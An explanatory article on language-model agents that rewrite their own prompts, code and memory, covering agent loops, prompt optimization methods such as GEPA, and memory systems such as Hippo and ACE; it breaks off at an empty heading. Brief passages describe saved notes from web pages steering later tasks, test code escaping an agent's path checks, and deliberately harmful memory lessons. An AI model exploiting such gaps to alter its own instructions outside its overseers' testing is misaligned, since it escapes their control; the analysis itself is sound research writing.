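# Language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and memory

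## The parts of a language-model agent and the idea of an agent boundary

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The model on its own only turns text into more text. The program around it sends the model a prompt, performs any action specified in the reply (such as reading a file or running a command), sends back the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programming.

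The scaffold of a language-model agent is everything except the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. It consists of the prompts, stored notes, tools and control code. Nearly all of this is text in files, which coding agents are built to edit, so an agent can edit its own scaffold. Since 2023, researchers have built a number of agents that do this. The model is usually frozen, meaning that its weights do not change during the process. In this setting, self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own scaffold and that affects its later behaviour. Researchers have now run many experiments on how much an agent can gain this way, but it is less clear what the "self" is once an agent can rewrite most of its own parts.

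Papers use the terms for an agent's parts loosely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. It treats "scaffold" as a near-synonym, and the difference matters little. An "evaluation harness", by contrast, wraps a whole agent to test it.

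### One turn of a coding agent

Commercial agents are large programs. The July 2026 version of Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code. Most of the code in such products handles safety, the user interface and extensions, and the working core is far smaller. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent that Barbaste and colleagues include for contrast, implements this core in about 100 lines. All of the eleven agents they examine run some version of the same loop, called ReAct (for reasoning and acting).

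The loop is easiest to follow in Ark, a small agent that Valente (2026) built for teaching and research and describes in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*. Its main loop takes 18 lines of Python. Suppose a user asks Ark to fix an off-by-one error in how an online shop splits its catalogue into pages. This is one of ten test tasks that ChatGPT generated from Valente's design rules and Valente reviewed by hand.

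Ark starts by assembling a prompt. The system prompt comes first. Its 33 lines of standing instructions give the model its role, list five tools and prescribe the form of every reply. Ark then adds the user's request, any project-specific instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, a short summary of the run so far (which files Ark has read, what it has searched for and whether it has run the tests), and a record of the four most recent steps.

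The model completes this prompt with three labelled fields: a thought, the name of one action, and its input. After a first step that lists the project's files, the action might be `read_file` and the input `products.py`. So far, the model has only produced text. Control code then checks that the text has the required form, finds the tool with that name and runs it. The contents of `products.py` go into Ark's memory, a list with one entry per step, and become part of the next prompt. If a reply is malformed, Ark asks once for a corrected version and stops the run if that fails too.

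The system prompt also forbids the model from writing a field called "Observation". In the ReAct format, an observation is the output of a tool, but models sometimes write one themselves before any tool has run. The agent needs control code to keep the model's text separate from actual tool output.

The run ends when the model names the action `finish` and supplies a patch (a list of lines to remove and add), or when Ark reaches its step limit. Ark checks the patch, shows it to the user and applies it only if the user approves.

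The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Ark has to resend any information the model needs. After four further steps, Ark drops the contents of `products.py` from the prompt and keeps only the file's name, in the summary. The information available to the model therefore depends on the scaffold, including details such as this four-step limit.

### Notation: θ and Σ

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) gives this division a notation. It represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters, or weights, and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold has four components, Σ = (p, m, T, g). Every symbol also carries a time index because each can change. A separate symbol, X, stands for the temporary state of a run, which is part of neither θ nor Σ.

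| Symbol | Meaning in the survey | Counterpart in Ark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ | parameters of the model | the weights of gpt-5.4-mini, the OpenAI model that Ark calls |
| p | structured prompts and system instructions | the system prompt and AGENTS.md |
| m | memory mechanisms, with their rules for retrieval and updating | the list of steps, and the rule that the last four enter the prompt |
| T | external tools and the interfaces for calling them | `list_files`, `read_file`, `find_text`, `run_tests`, `finish` |
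| g | further control logic, such as routing, scheduling and safety constraints | the main loop, the step limit, the format check, the request for approval |
| X | short-lived state of the current run, such as intermediate plans and working memory | the entries that the list of steps holds during a run |

The agent's behaviour is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action A in each state X. The policy depends on both parts of the agent, θ and Σ, so one can write it as π(A | X; θ, Σ).

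It helps to spell this out a little further than the survey does. Call c the part of the scaffold that turns the current state into a prompt, and d the part that turns the model's output into an action. Then

π(A | X; θ, Σ) = the sum of P(y | c(X); θ) over all outputs y for which d(y) = A.

The probability of an action is the total probability that the model gives to all the texts the scaffold would carry out as that action. Only P comes from the frozen model. An edit to the scaffold can change c or d, and either change will alter the action's probability without changing θ.

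Ren and colleagues describe three ways an edit can change what an agent does without changing the model, and Ark has an example of each. First, an edit can change the context the model receives. During development, Valente noticed that the model sometimes patched files that Ark had never read, so he added a line to the system prompt that requires reading a file before changing it. Second, an edit can change which actions are available. If `run_tests` is removed from the list of tools, Ark can no longer test anything, whatever the model writes. Third, an edit can change how the control code interprets the model's output. Models often get the content of a patch right but miscount the lines in its header, and the standard tool then rejects the whole patch. Ark's control code recounts the lines and repairs the header, so the same output can fix the bug instead of doing nothing.

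Changing only the scaffold can have a large effect. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that automatic changes to a coding agent's scaffold raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, from 69.7 to 77.0 with the same model throughout. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on LawBench, where the task is to pick the right criminal charge out of 191 for a summary of a Chinese case. Changes to the scaffold alone raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%. But the later versions of that scaffold centred on a conventional statistical text classifier, which the agent's code trained and tuned. So although the language model's weights were frozen, another part of the agent had learned.

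Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a benchmark score belongs to the whole configured system, not to the model alone.

### Changes that last and text that vanishes

Each turn of the loop adds text to the prompt, which changes what the model does next. If that counted as self-modification, all agents would modify themselves all the time and the term would be useless. Ren and colleagues count only changes that last beyond the end of the task, when the state X normally disappears but θ and Σ carry over.

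During a run, Ark finds out that the shop's catalogue code is in `products.py` and has this fact in X. Ark starts each run with an empty memory list, so the fact is lost when the run ends. Valente mentions saving the list to disk as a natural extension. If Ark did this, the fact would become part of m and shape later runs. Whatever its content, text belongs to m if some part of the scaffold loads it again after the task is over. Codex already has a memory of this sort, which the agent itself maintains across sessions.

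The survey counts a change as lasting even if the agent later undoes it, as long as it was in place to affect later tasks. This criterion is only as precise as the definition of a task, which is clear enough for a bug fix but much less clear for an agent that works on one project for weeks.

In the survey's notation, an improvement to the scaffold changes Σ at time t into a new Σ at time t + 1 and leaves θ unchanged. The new version depends on the earlier ones (so the system can go back) and on the logs, criticisms and proposed edits produced by running the agent. In experiments, several programs usually share this work. An editor writes the change. An evaluator, either a set of tests or a scoring program, assesses the changed agent. An outer loop picks the agent to edit next, runs the evaluator, and keeps or discards the result. Some systems also have an archive of earlier versions from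 which later ones descend.

The editor may or may not be the agent whose scaffold is changing. On LawBench, a different and stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, edited the scaffold of an agent that ran on gpt-oss-120b. That experiment shows what scaffold changes can do, but it is not self-modification in the strict sense.

### Cartesian separation and embedded agents

In the basic model of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, an agent sends actions to an environment, the environment sends back observations and rewards, and nothing else passes between them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this separation as the typical assumption when there is a single learning agent. It is called Cartesian separation, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances.

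The purest example of a boundary between agent and environment is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

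Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain what this leaves out with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller and learns about it only from the screen, and he never has to think about his own brain, since his brain isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is an embedded agent, and Demski and Garrabrant list four features of her situation:

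- she has no well-defined channels for input and output;
- she is smaller than her environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it;
- she can reason about herself and improve herself;
- she consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and those parts are ordinary pieces of the world that her actions can change. She can damage herself for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant ask how she could be sure of changing herself only in ways that help. Theorists have proved a few results on this question for idealised agents.

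Embeddedness also undermines the guarantees that make AIXI attractive. They assume that the true environment is one of the computable environments AIXI considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a world containing a second AIXI is not one of these, because AIXI itself is not computable. The guarantees therefore don't apply in such a world.

Where a language-model agent falls depends on how it was built. Ark is fairly close to Alexei. It works on a temporary copy of the user's project, its file tools reject any path outside that copy, and its own prompt and code are elsewhere. The separation still has a gap, because Ark tests a patch by running the project's test suite, which executes whatever code the project now contains, including code the model has just written. The path checks apply to Ark's file tools but not to that code.

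AGENTS.md sits in the project folder next to `products.py`, so it looks like part of the environment, but the scaffold also loads it into every prompt, which makes it part of p. An agent that worked on the project directly could therefore modify itself by editing AGENTS.md with the same tool it uses on `products.py`, and it would then behave differently on every later run.

Ark reaches gpt-5.4-mini over the internet, and none of its tools can change the model's weights, θ. So an agent with a frozen model can be embedded with respect to its scaffold and still have a core that its actions never alter. Neither Alexei nor Emmy quite matches this mixture.

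The agent boundary is the line between what counts as the agent and what counts as its environment. AIXI's definition fixes this line, but for language-model agents that rewrite themselves someone has to choose where to draw it, and researchers use different criteria. Ren and colleagues note that retraining θ leaves the decision problem unchanged, whereas an edit to Σ can add actions or change the form in which observations arrive, both of which reinforcement learning normally takes as given.

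### The benchmarks, and why held-out tasks matter

Most experiments on self-modification use a public benchmark as the evaluator, and three of them come up repeatedly.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a real bug or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and it has to produce a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. Of 138 hard problems OpenAI audited, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description, and leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. These problems make the benchmark a poor way to compare models. They matter less when comparing two scaffolds around one frozen model, because the model has memorised the same solutions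 in both cases. A new scaffold might still score higher, though, by drawing out more of what the model remembers.

Polyglot (short for Aider Polyglot) consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails on its first attempt gets the test results and one more try.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a command line, such as compiling a program or repairing a misconfigured system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, an isolated software container to work in, a set of tests and a reference solution. The rise from 69.7 to 77.0 mentioned above amounts to only six or seven tasks.

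Held-out tasks are used only for the final measurement, never to write or select changes. They matter because an outer loop tries many versions of a scaffold and keeps the ones that score well. Some will score well because the editor added advice that fits only the tasks used to write or select changes. Something similar happened to Ark within single tasks. In both of its failures on Valente's ten tasks, the patch passed the tests Ark could run but failed hidden ones. One patch renamed a function but left another module in the project using the old name.

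Other versions will score well by luck, and even a small search can produce a large apparent gain. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) divides Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 tasks for development and 53 held-out ones, and its starting agent solved 21 of the 36, or 58%. Suppose for simplicity that the agent has an independent 58% chance of solving each task. The score on 36 tasks then has a standard deviation of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 36), about 8 percentage points. If an outer loop tests ten scaffolds that are all exactly as good as the original, the best of the ten will on average appear about 13 points better. The true figure is smaller because an agent solves some real tasks nearly always and others never, but gains of this size are common in the literature, so it is worth checking that they aren't noise.

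Chance matters less when the test is large. Hebbar and colleagues used the same grader and the same 913 test cases both to guide their changes on LawBench and to report the result. That is poor practice, but luck on 913 cases can't produce a rise of 36.5 points.

Tasks hidden from the editor are still not held out if the outer loop uses their scores to decide which version to keep, because that selection also favors versions that got lucky on those tasks.

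## How prompts are rewritten automatically

The system prompt is the easiest part of a scaffold to change, because it is plain text and an edit takes effect on the next call to the model. People have mostly improved prompts by trial and error. In automatic prompt optimization, a program improves the prompt instead. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) describes the procedure that most methods share.

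The program runs the agent with its current prompt on a small batch of tasks. It records the scores and often the traces, which are full logs of what the agent wrote and did. A language model acting as the editor reads this record and writes a new prompt. The program tries the new prompt, keeps it if the score improves, and starts again. The tasks used to decide which prompts to keep are called validation tasks, and they are not held out because they influence that choice.

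### A search for the highest expected score

Let R(p, x) be the agent's score on task x with prompt p, while the weights θ and the rest of the scaffold stay fixed. The goal is the prompt with the highest expected score over the tasks the agent will face:

p* = argmax J(p), where J(p) = E[R(p, x)].

Nobody can compute J exactly, so the program estimates it by averaging the scores on n tasks. The variance of this estimate is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the score on a single task. Each run of the agent on a task, called a rollout, takes time and money, so n is usually small and the estimate is noisy. A prompt is a string of text, so J has no derivative that would show which way to change it, and the program has to guess changes and test them.

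Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, write one round of the search as

p(t+1) = Π[p(t) ⊕ ρ(p(t), φ(t))].

Here φ(t) is the feedback from running the current prompt, ρ is the change the editor proposes, ⊕ applies the change, and Π accepts or rejects the result.

### One failure and one revision

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested a rewriting loop on a prompt with planted errors, so the cause of many failures was known in advance. The agent was a small model, Qwen3-4B, answering reasoning questions. Its prompt had three sensible lines: think briefly, end with "Answer:", and give option letters for multiple-choice questions. The experiment added three bad rules, one of which was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, so that 47 would become 50. Accuracy on arithmetic questions fell from 80% to 27%.

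The same model was then given the prompt, one failed question, the agent's response and the correct answer, and it wrote a short diagnosis and a complete new prompt. In five of six cases with a rounding failure, the model concluded that the agent had applied the rule where the question did not call for it. The new prompt kept the rule but told the agent to round "only if explicitly instructed". All five revisions fixed the failed question and at least half of the failures that the rule caused. None of the diagnoses identified the rule itself as a mistake.

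Across all 28 revisions of this prompt, including those made in response to other kinds of failure, the average score on the 180 questions that supplied the failures rose from 53.3% to 58.7%. A second experiment, in which the rounding rule was the only planted error, measured scores on 240 held-out questions. A single revision added between 2.2 and 4.4 points, depending on the feedback and on how much of the prompt the editor could change. Eight rounds, with a separate set of questions to screen out harmful changes, added 14.5 points. The rule had cut the score on arithmetic, one of six categories, from 90% to 10%, so this was about all there was to gain. Eight rounds on a prompt without the rule added only 0.4 points.

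### From APE to textual gradients

The first well-known method, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), involves little iteration. It shows a model some solved examples, asks for instructions that would produce those answers, and keeps the one that scores best. An optional version repeats the search around the best instructions, but *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) notes that it stops improving within a few rounds.

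OPRO, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, shows the editor earlier prompts with their scores. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a request of this kind, which lists the prompts from worst to best, asks what makes the better ones better, and then asks for new prompts that should score higher. The scores show which prompts worked, but the editor has to infer why.

ProTeGi, also from 2023, uses the failures themselves. A model criticises the prompt on the examples it got wrong and then edits it to meet the criticism. Its developers called the criticism a "textual gradient", and TextGrad later extended the idea to systems with several components. The name comes from the training of neural networks, where the gradient of the error indicates how to change each weight, and the chain rule carries that information back from the output to the weights. Melcer, Chen and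 colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, spell out the textual version:

1. Ask a model how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. This stands in for ∂L/∂y, where L is the error and y the answer.
2. Ask how the prompt should change so that the answers improve in that way. This stands in for ∂L/∂p.
3. Ask for a new prompt that follows this advice. This stands in for the update p′ = p − α ∂L/∂p.

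The procedure has no equivalent of the step size α. The new prompt may also be no better than the old one, so many methods test it before accepting it.

### Promptbreeder and GEPA

Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolves a population of prompts. Each member has a task prompt and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for changing task prompts. The program compares two members and overwrites the weaker with a mutated copy of the stronger. Sometimes it also has the model rewrite the mutation prompt. Mutation prompts have no scores of their own, so one survives only if the task prompts paired with it score well. Promptbreeder can therefore improve how it changes task prompts, but the instruction it uses to rewrite mutation prompts stays fixed.

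GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) combines evolution with written feedback. It is the method of Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, and much of the 2026 work measures itself against it. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, at first only the original prompt. If a system uses several prompts, a candidate is a full set of them, and GEPA edits one at a time. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool and run it on a few training tasks.
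2. Give the editor the current prompt, the traces, the scores and any text the evaluator produced, such as a compiler's error messages. The editor writes a new prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the score does not improve, drop it.
4. Otherwise add it to the pool and score it on all the validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation tasks.

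In step 1, GEPA sometimes picks a candidate with a lower average than the best one. Suppose prompt A solves validation tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA discards C as a parent because A does at least as well on every task and better on task 3. It keeps B because B solves a task that A doesn't. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. Later prompts can therefore include B's method for task 4. In a test on four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best candidate.

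The resulting prompts can be long and specific. One system that Agrawal and colleagues optimized answers questions that need facts from several documents. After a first search, it writes a second query. The original prompt for this step was one line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned it into a page of advice on finding what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should target the region.

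Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks: two that require combining documents (HotpotQA and HoVer), one on following precise instructions (IFBench), one on protecting private data when passing on a request (PUPA), and two in mathematics (AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math). GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.8. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, with 38% to GEPA's 32%. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA averaged 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad and 58.7 for MIPROv2, an optimizer that also chooses worked examples to put in the prompt. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, which means that much of their content was not specific to one model.

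### How GEPA's results have held up

Chen re-ran GEPA in November 2026 and added a much simpler method as a control. In each round, the control gives a model a few random solved examples, has it write a prompt, and scores that prompt on validation tasks. It keeps the highest-scoring prompt. The model is never shown a failure or an earlier prompt, so the control is close to APE. The table gives average scores over the same six benchmarks.

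| Method | Original, Qwen3-8B | Re-run, Qwen3-8B | Original, GPT-4.1 mini | Re-run, GPT-4.1 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 54.8 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 61.1 |
| Propose and select only | – | 62.1 | – | 61.1 |

GEPA still gained roughly 10 points, but the control nearly matched it with 55% fewer rollouts. The tie on GPT-4.1 mini slightly overstates the control's performance, because Chen gave it a far larger budget on HoVer after a small first run had done badly. With that first run, the control's average would have been 59.6. Although the averages were equal, GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and by almost 5 on LiveBench-Math, where reading traces may help to locate a mistake in a chain of steps. The control did better on PUPA and IFBench, where a short statement of the rule was enough. On PUPA,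 GEPA's longer prompt included special cases from the training tasks that didn't carry over to the test.

Singh and colleagues dropped the loop. They gave a coding agent a file of logs from 35 to 50 tasks and asked it to write a better prompt in a single pass. The agent wrote small programs to count things across all the logs. In one case, it found that 123 of 284 calls to a tool were exact duplicates, which an editor reading a few traces at a time would probably miss. The single pass cost about $1.60 per prompt and, with the same data for every method, raised scores on four agent benchmarks by an average of 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA. Most of the lead came from two benchmarks. On a third, the difference was under a point, which is too small to be meaningful with 40 test tasks, and GEPA scored clearly higher on the spreadsheet benchmark. GEPA also had a budget of only 120 evaluations,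 although doubling it on one benchmark produced the same prompt. When the search methods were given extra validation data and free use of the environment, the single pass led on only two of the four benchmarks.

Prompt search may help stronger models less. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it produced no statistically significant improvement in accuracy on frontier reasoning models. On 190 very hard questions, all six optimization methods tied. *p1* (2026), which trains prompts on a few well-chosen questions, found that GEPA scored close to the unoptimized model on competition mathematics. But *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model improved from 85.2% to 90.8% on held-out questions from MATH-500 (p = 0.005). Part of that gain came from instructions about the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of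 decimals, which made answers that had been close to the expected ones match them.

Optimization can also make a prompt worse. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which covers 141 optimization runs on eight models, MIPROv2 usually produced a prompt that scored lower than the one it started with. Improvements on validation tasks also tend to shrink on new ones. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found an average gain of 7.9 points in validation but 5.2 on held-out tests. Zhou and Cheng found average gains of 6.5 and 4.5 points over 45 runs, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a validation gain of 4.9 points became a loss of 1.7 on the held-out test.

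The largest gap between validation and test scores is in Chen's results for the control on IFBench, where the chosen prompt scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test. Chen attributes such gaps to selecting a prompt that scored well by luck on a small validation set. Luck can't explain the whole gap here, because if all 20 candidates had a true accuracy of 51.5%, the best score on 30 validation tasks would be about 17 points too high on average, not 45. The validation tasks were probably also much easier than the test tasks.

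### Deliberately wrong feedback

If written feedback works like a gradient, wrong feedback should push the prompt in the wrong direction. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond (a 198-question subset of GPQA), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (calculations with made-up operators). The optimizer had 30 training questions for each task. Normally, the editor saw the agent's answer next to the correct one. In the wrong-feedback condition, it saw a false answer presented as correct: the next option on the list for GPQA, a random answer for Web of Lies, and the true result plus a random number between −10 and 10 for arithmetic.

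Each run went through the training questions once, three at a time, for ten rounds of rewriting. Some versions accepted every new prompt, and Melcer and colleagues ran each of these 30 times. Others generated three candidate prompts per round and tested them on 50 validation questions, and these ran five times each. The versions also differed in whether the editor followed the three gradient-like steps or wrote the new prompt directly.

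None of the 12 comparisons between correct and wrong feedback showed a significant loss. The lowest p-value was 0.198, against a threshold of 0.0125. The comparisons could have missed a modest loss, because each had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) with 30 runs and only a 12% chance with five. In a longer test of 100 rounds on false answers, the agent did not learn to give them either.

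Melcer and colleagues' explanation is that optimization mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough for the length limit. An editor can work out such advice from the agent's outputs even if the answer key is wrong. Consistent with this, asking the model to improve the prompt without any training questions raised scores on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. On both sets of puzzles, feedback helped more than this request alone. The answers do sometimes matter, since removing the answer key lowered scores on Web of Lies when the program accepted every rewrite.

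One of the highest-scoring prompts for Web of Lies contains a false instruction that came from a grading error. Some of these puzzles have no determinate answer, so "unknown" is sometimes correct, but Claude gave that answer far too often. In this run, a second model graded the answers without seeing the key and marked a correct "unknown" as an error. The editor then wrote into the prompt, in capital letters, that the puzzles always have definite answers. This raised the score because "unknown" was rarely right.

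False answers may do more harm in the evaluator than in the feedback. In an exploratory test on Multistep Arithmetic, scores fell when the validation answers were wrong as well as the training answers (p = 0.024). The other five tests of this kind in the main experiment found no significant effect.

The closest response to Melcer and colleagues is a study by He that varied which failure the editor saw. Qwen3-4B fixed a question 20 points more often after seeing its own failure on that question than after seeing another failure of the same kind. For a second small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not significant. The content of feedback can therefore affect an edit. The two results are compatible, because Melcer and colleagues measured held-out scores, and fixing the question shown did not reliably raise those.

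Zhou and Cheng got a similar result when they compared nine kinds of evidence for the editor. Showing it only failures gave the largest average gain on held-out questions, 8.0 points, but most of that gain came from one of the five datasets, LiveBench-Math. On the other four, showing only failures added 1.5 points on average. An editor that saw no examples, only the task description and the current prompt, added 2.5 when the program tested its proposals before accepting them. *STEVE* (2026) also found failures more useful than successes, though long runs on failures alone made the prompt bloated and eventually lowered scores.

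### When prompt optimization is self-modification

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the prompts used by a different agent running GPT-5.4-mini. The second agent only supplied the logs, so the experiments do not involve self-modification.

The case is less clear if one model does both jobs, as in the experiments of Zhou and Cheng and of He. In the notation introduced earlier, the agent that does the tasks is (θ, Σ) and the editor is (θ, Σ′). They share weights but have different instructions, and the optimizer changes only Σ. This is self-modification if the agent is just the model, but if the agent includes the scaffold, one agent is editing another that runs on the same model. The distinction matters for whether gains can build on each other. A better arithmetic prompt does not improve the editor, which edits no better in round eight than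 in round one. Promptbreeder comes closer to self-modification because its mutation prompts improve too, but a fixed outside program still runs the whole process.

An agent modifies itself in the full sense when it edits its own standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md, or saves notes for later tasks. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an assistant that can, at a user's request, run GEPA on the prompt of an agent from the assistant's own software framework. If the assistant then adopted the resulting prompt as its own, it would be using GEPA to modify itself.

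Such an agent also loses the testing that outside optimizers usually provide. GEPA tests each new prompt before adding it to the pool and discards bad ones, but an edit to AGENTS.md takes effect on the next run whether or not anyone has tested it. In experiments by He, Qwen3-4B rewrote a prompt with no planted errors after seeing one failure, and accuracy fell by 19 points on average when nothing screened the result. Most of the loss came from rewrites that changed the line about the length and form of answers, which had nothing wrong with it.

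## How agents write and reuse their own memory

An agent can change the text it will receive in later tasks by editing AGENTS.md, or by writing notes while it works and loading them again afterwards. Some systems write a note after every task. These notes are part of m in the notation of Ren and colleagues.

### One note from start to finish

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system for agents and includes excerpts from its records that let readers follow a single note. The agent was working on a copy of an online shop in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, and had to find how much the customer had spent on food-related shopping in March 2023. All eight of its attempts failed.

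A language model then compared each attempt with the correct answer and diagnosed the error. It found, for instance, that the agent had overlooked a cake topper and left out the items' share of the shipping costs. The model used these diagnoses to write a lesson for each attempt and then one general note, titled "Audit complete orders and allocate related shipping". It was told not to copy product names or dates, which would be useless in other tasks. The program checked the note against similar ones for duplicates and contradictions and stored it.

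A later task asked how much the customer had spent on home decoration on 29 January 2023. The program searched its store for notes with a similar meaning and offered the model five. The model could have rejected them all, but it picked this one, and the control code pasted it into the prompt as an optional hint. The agent correctly answered $265.69 in all eight attempts. Without memory, it answered $260.69 all eight times because it left out $5 of shipping.

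The note helped because it carried over the benchmark's convention that spending includes shipping. The agent could hardly have guessed this, and the model that wrote the diagnoses could infer it only from the correct answer to the first task. The note's method of dividing up shipping costs was not always right. On a third task, the agent retrieved the same note and failed all eight times, as it did without memory.

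### Why an old note works like an instruction

The model receives the agent's saved note and the system prompt as text in one long prompt, and it does not remember writing the note. An instruction like "open every order and add the shipping" reads the same whether a developer or the agent wrote it, so an edit to the memory m can have the same effect as an edit to the prompt p.

The wording around a note can soften this. Hippo's prompt, for example, includes an instruction to use a hint only if it clearly fits the task. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code keeps the user's instructions in CLAUDE.md files and keeps its own notes, based on the user's corrections and preferences, in a separate "auto memory". Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of auto memory into every session. According to Anthropic, Claude treats both kinds of file as context,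 not as enforced configuration, so the software doesn't enforce the user's rules over the agent's notes. A check in the control code, by contrast, applies regardless of what the model writes. If an agent saves a sentence from a web page or an email in its memory, that sentence can also steer it in later tasks.

Agents don't always follow their notes. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) found that agents reliably depend on full records of past attempts but often overlook or misread short summaries of them, partly because the summaries are too general to be useful. In one of its experiments, cited by *Hippo*, replacing condensed lessons with meaningless symbols sometimes did not lower success at all.

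### Reflections and stored programs

*SelfMem* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two systems from 2023 among the forerunners of today's self-improving agents. One of them, Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, turns feedback on an attempt into a written reflection, stores it, and shows it to the agent on later attempts. The lesson for each attempt in *Hippo* is a reflection of this kind.

Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, plays the video game Minecraft and stores programs instead of advice. It writes a program for a small goal, corrects it using error messages and feedback from the game, and adds it to a library of skills once it has confirmed that the goal was reached. A stored program runs the same way every time the agent calls it, while a reflection helps only if the model follows it. Each new skill therefore gives the agent a new action as well as new text, much like the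 tools some later agents write for themselves mid-task.

### Agentic Context Engineering

Reflexion's notes are short comments on particular attempts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, wanted a memory that could grow into a detailed manual. Their system, ACE, keeps a "playbook", a list of separate entries that may each hold a strategy, a fact about the subject or a common mistake. Every entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often it has helped and how often it has misled. After each task, ACE updates the playbook in four steps:

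1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector reads the log and any feedback, such as an error message or the correct answer, and draws lessons from them in up to five rounds.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new entries.
4. Ordinary code adds these entries to the playbook, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates.

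The Generator, Reflector and Curator are the same frozen model with different prompts, so a stronger model is not teaching a weaker one.

The main test was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, files, payments and so on. With DeepSeek-V3.1, an ordinary ReAct agent averaged 42.4 across four measures of success. ACE raised this to 59.4 with a playbook built from training tasks, compared with 46.4 for a prompt optimized by GEPA. ACE still averaged 57.2 when the Reflector was not given correct answers. It can also update the playbook during the test, after answering each task. In this mode it averaged 56.1 starting from an empty playbook and 59.5 starting from the one built in training.

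ACE could do without correct answers on AppWorld because faulty code usually produces an error message, but a wrong label in a financial document does not. On FiNER, which tests such labelling, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it learned during the test with correct answers, but without them accuracy fell to 67.3%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also had the Reflector write deliberately harmful lessons. Harmful lessons at one in every five steps reduced the gain from training by only about 2 points, but at every step they brought accuracy down to 66.7%, lower than the model achieved without a playbook. This is a harsher test than the false answers in Melcer and colleagues' experiments, because the Reflector was instructed to do damage.

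### Context collapse

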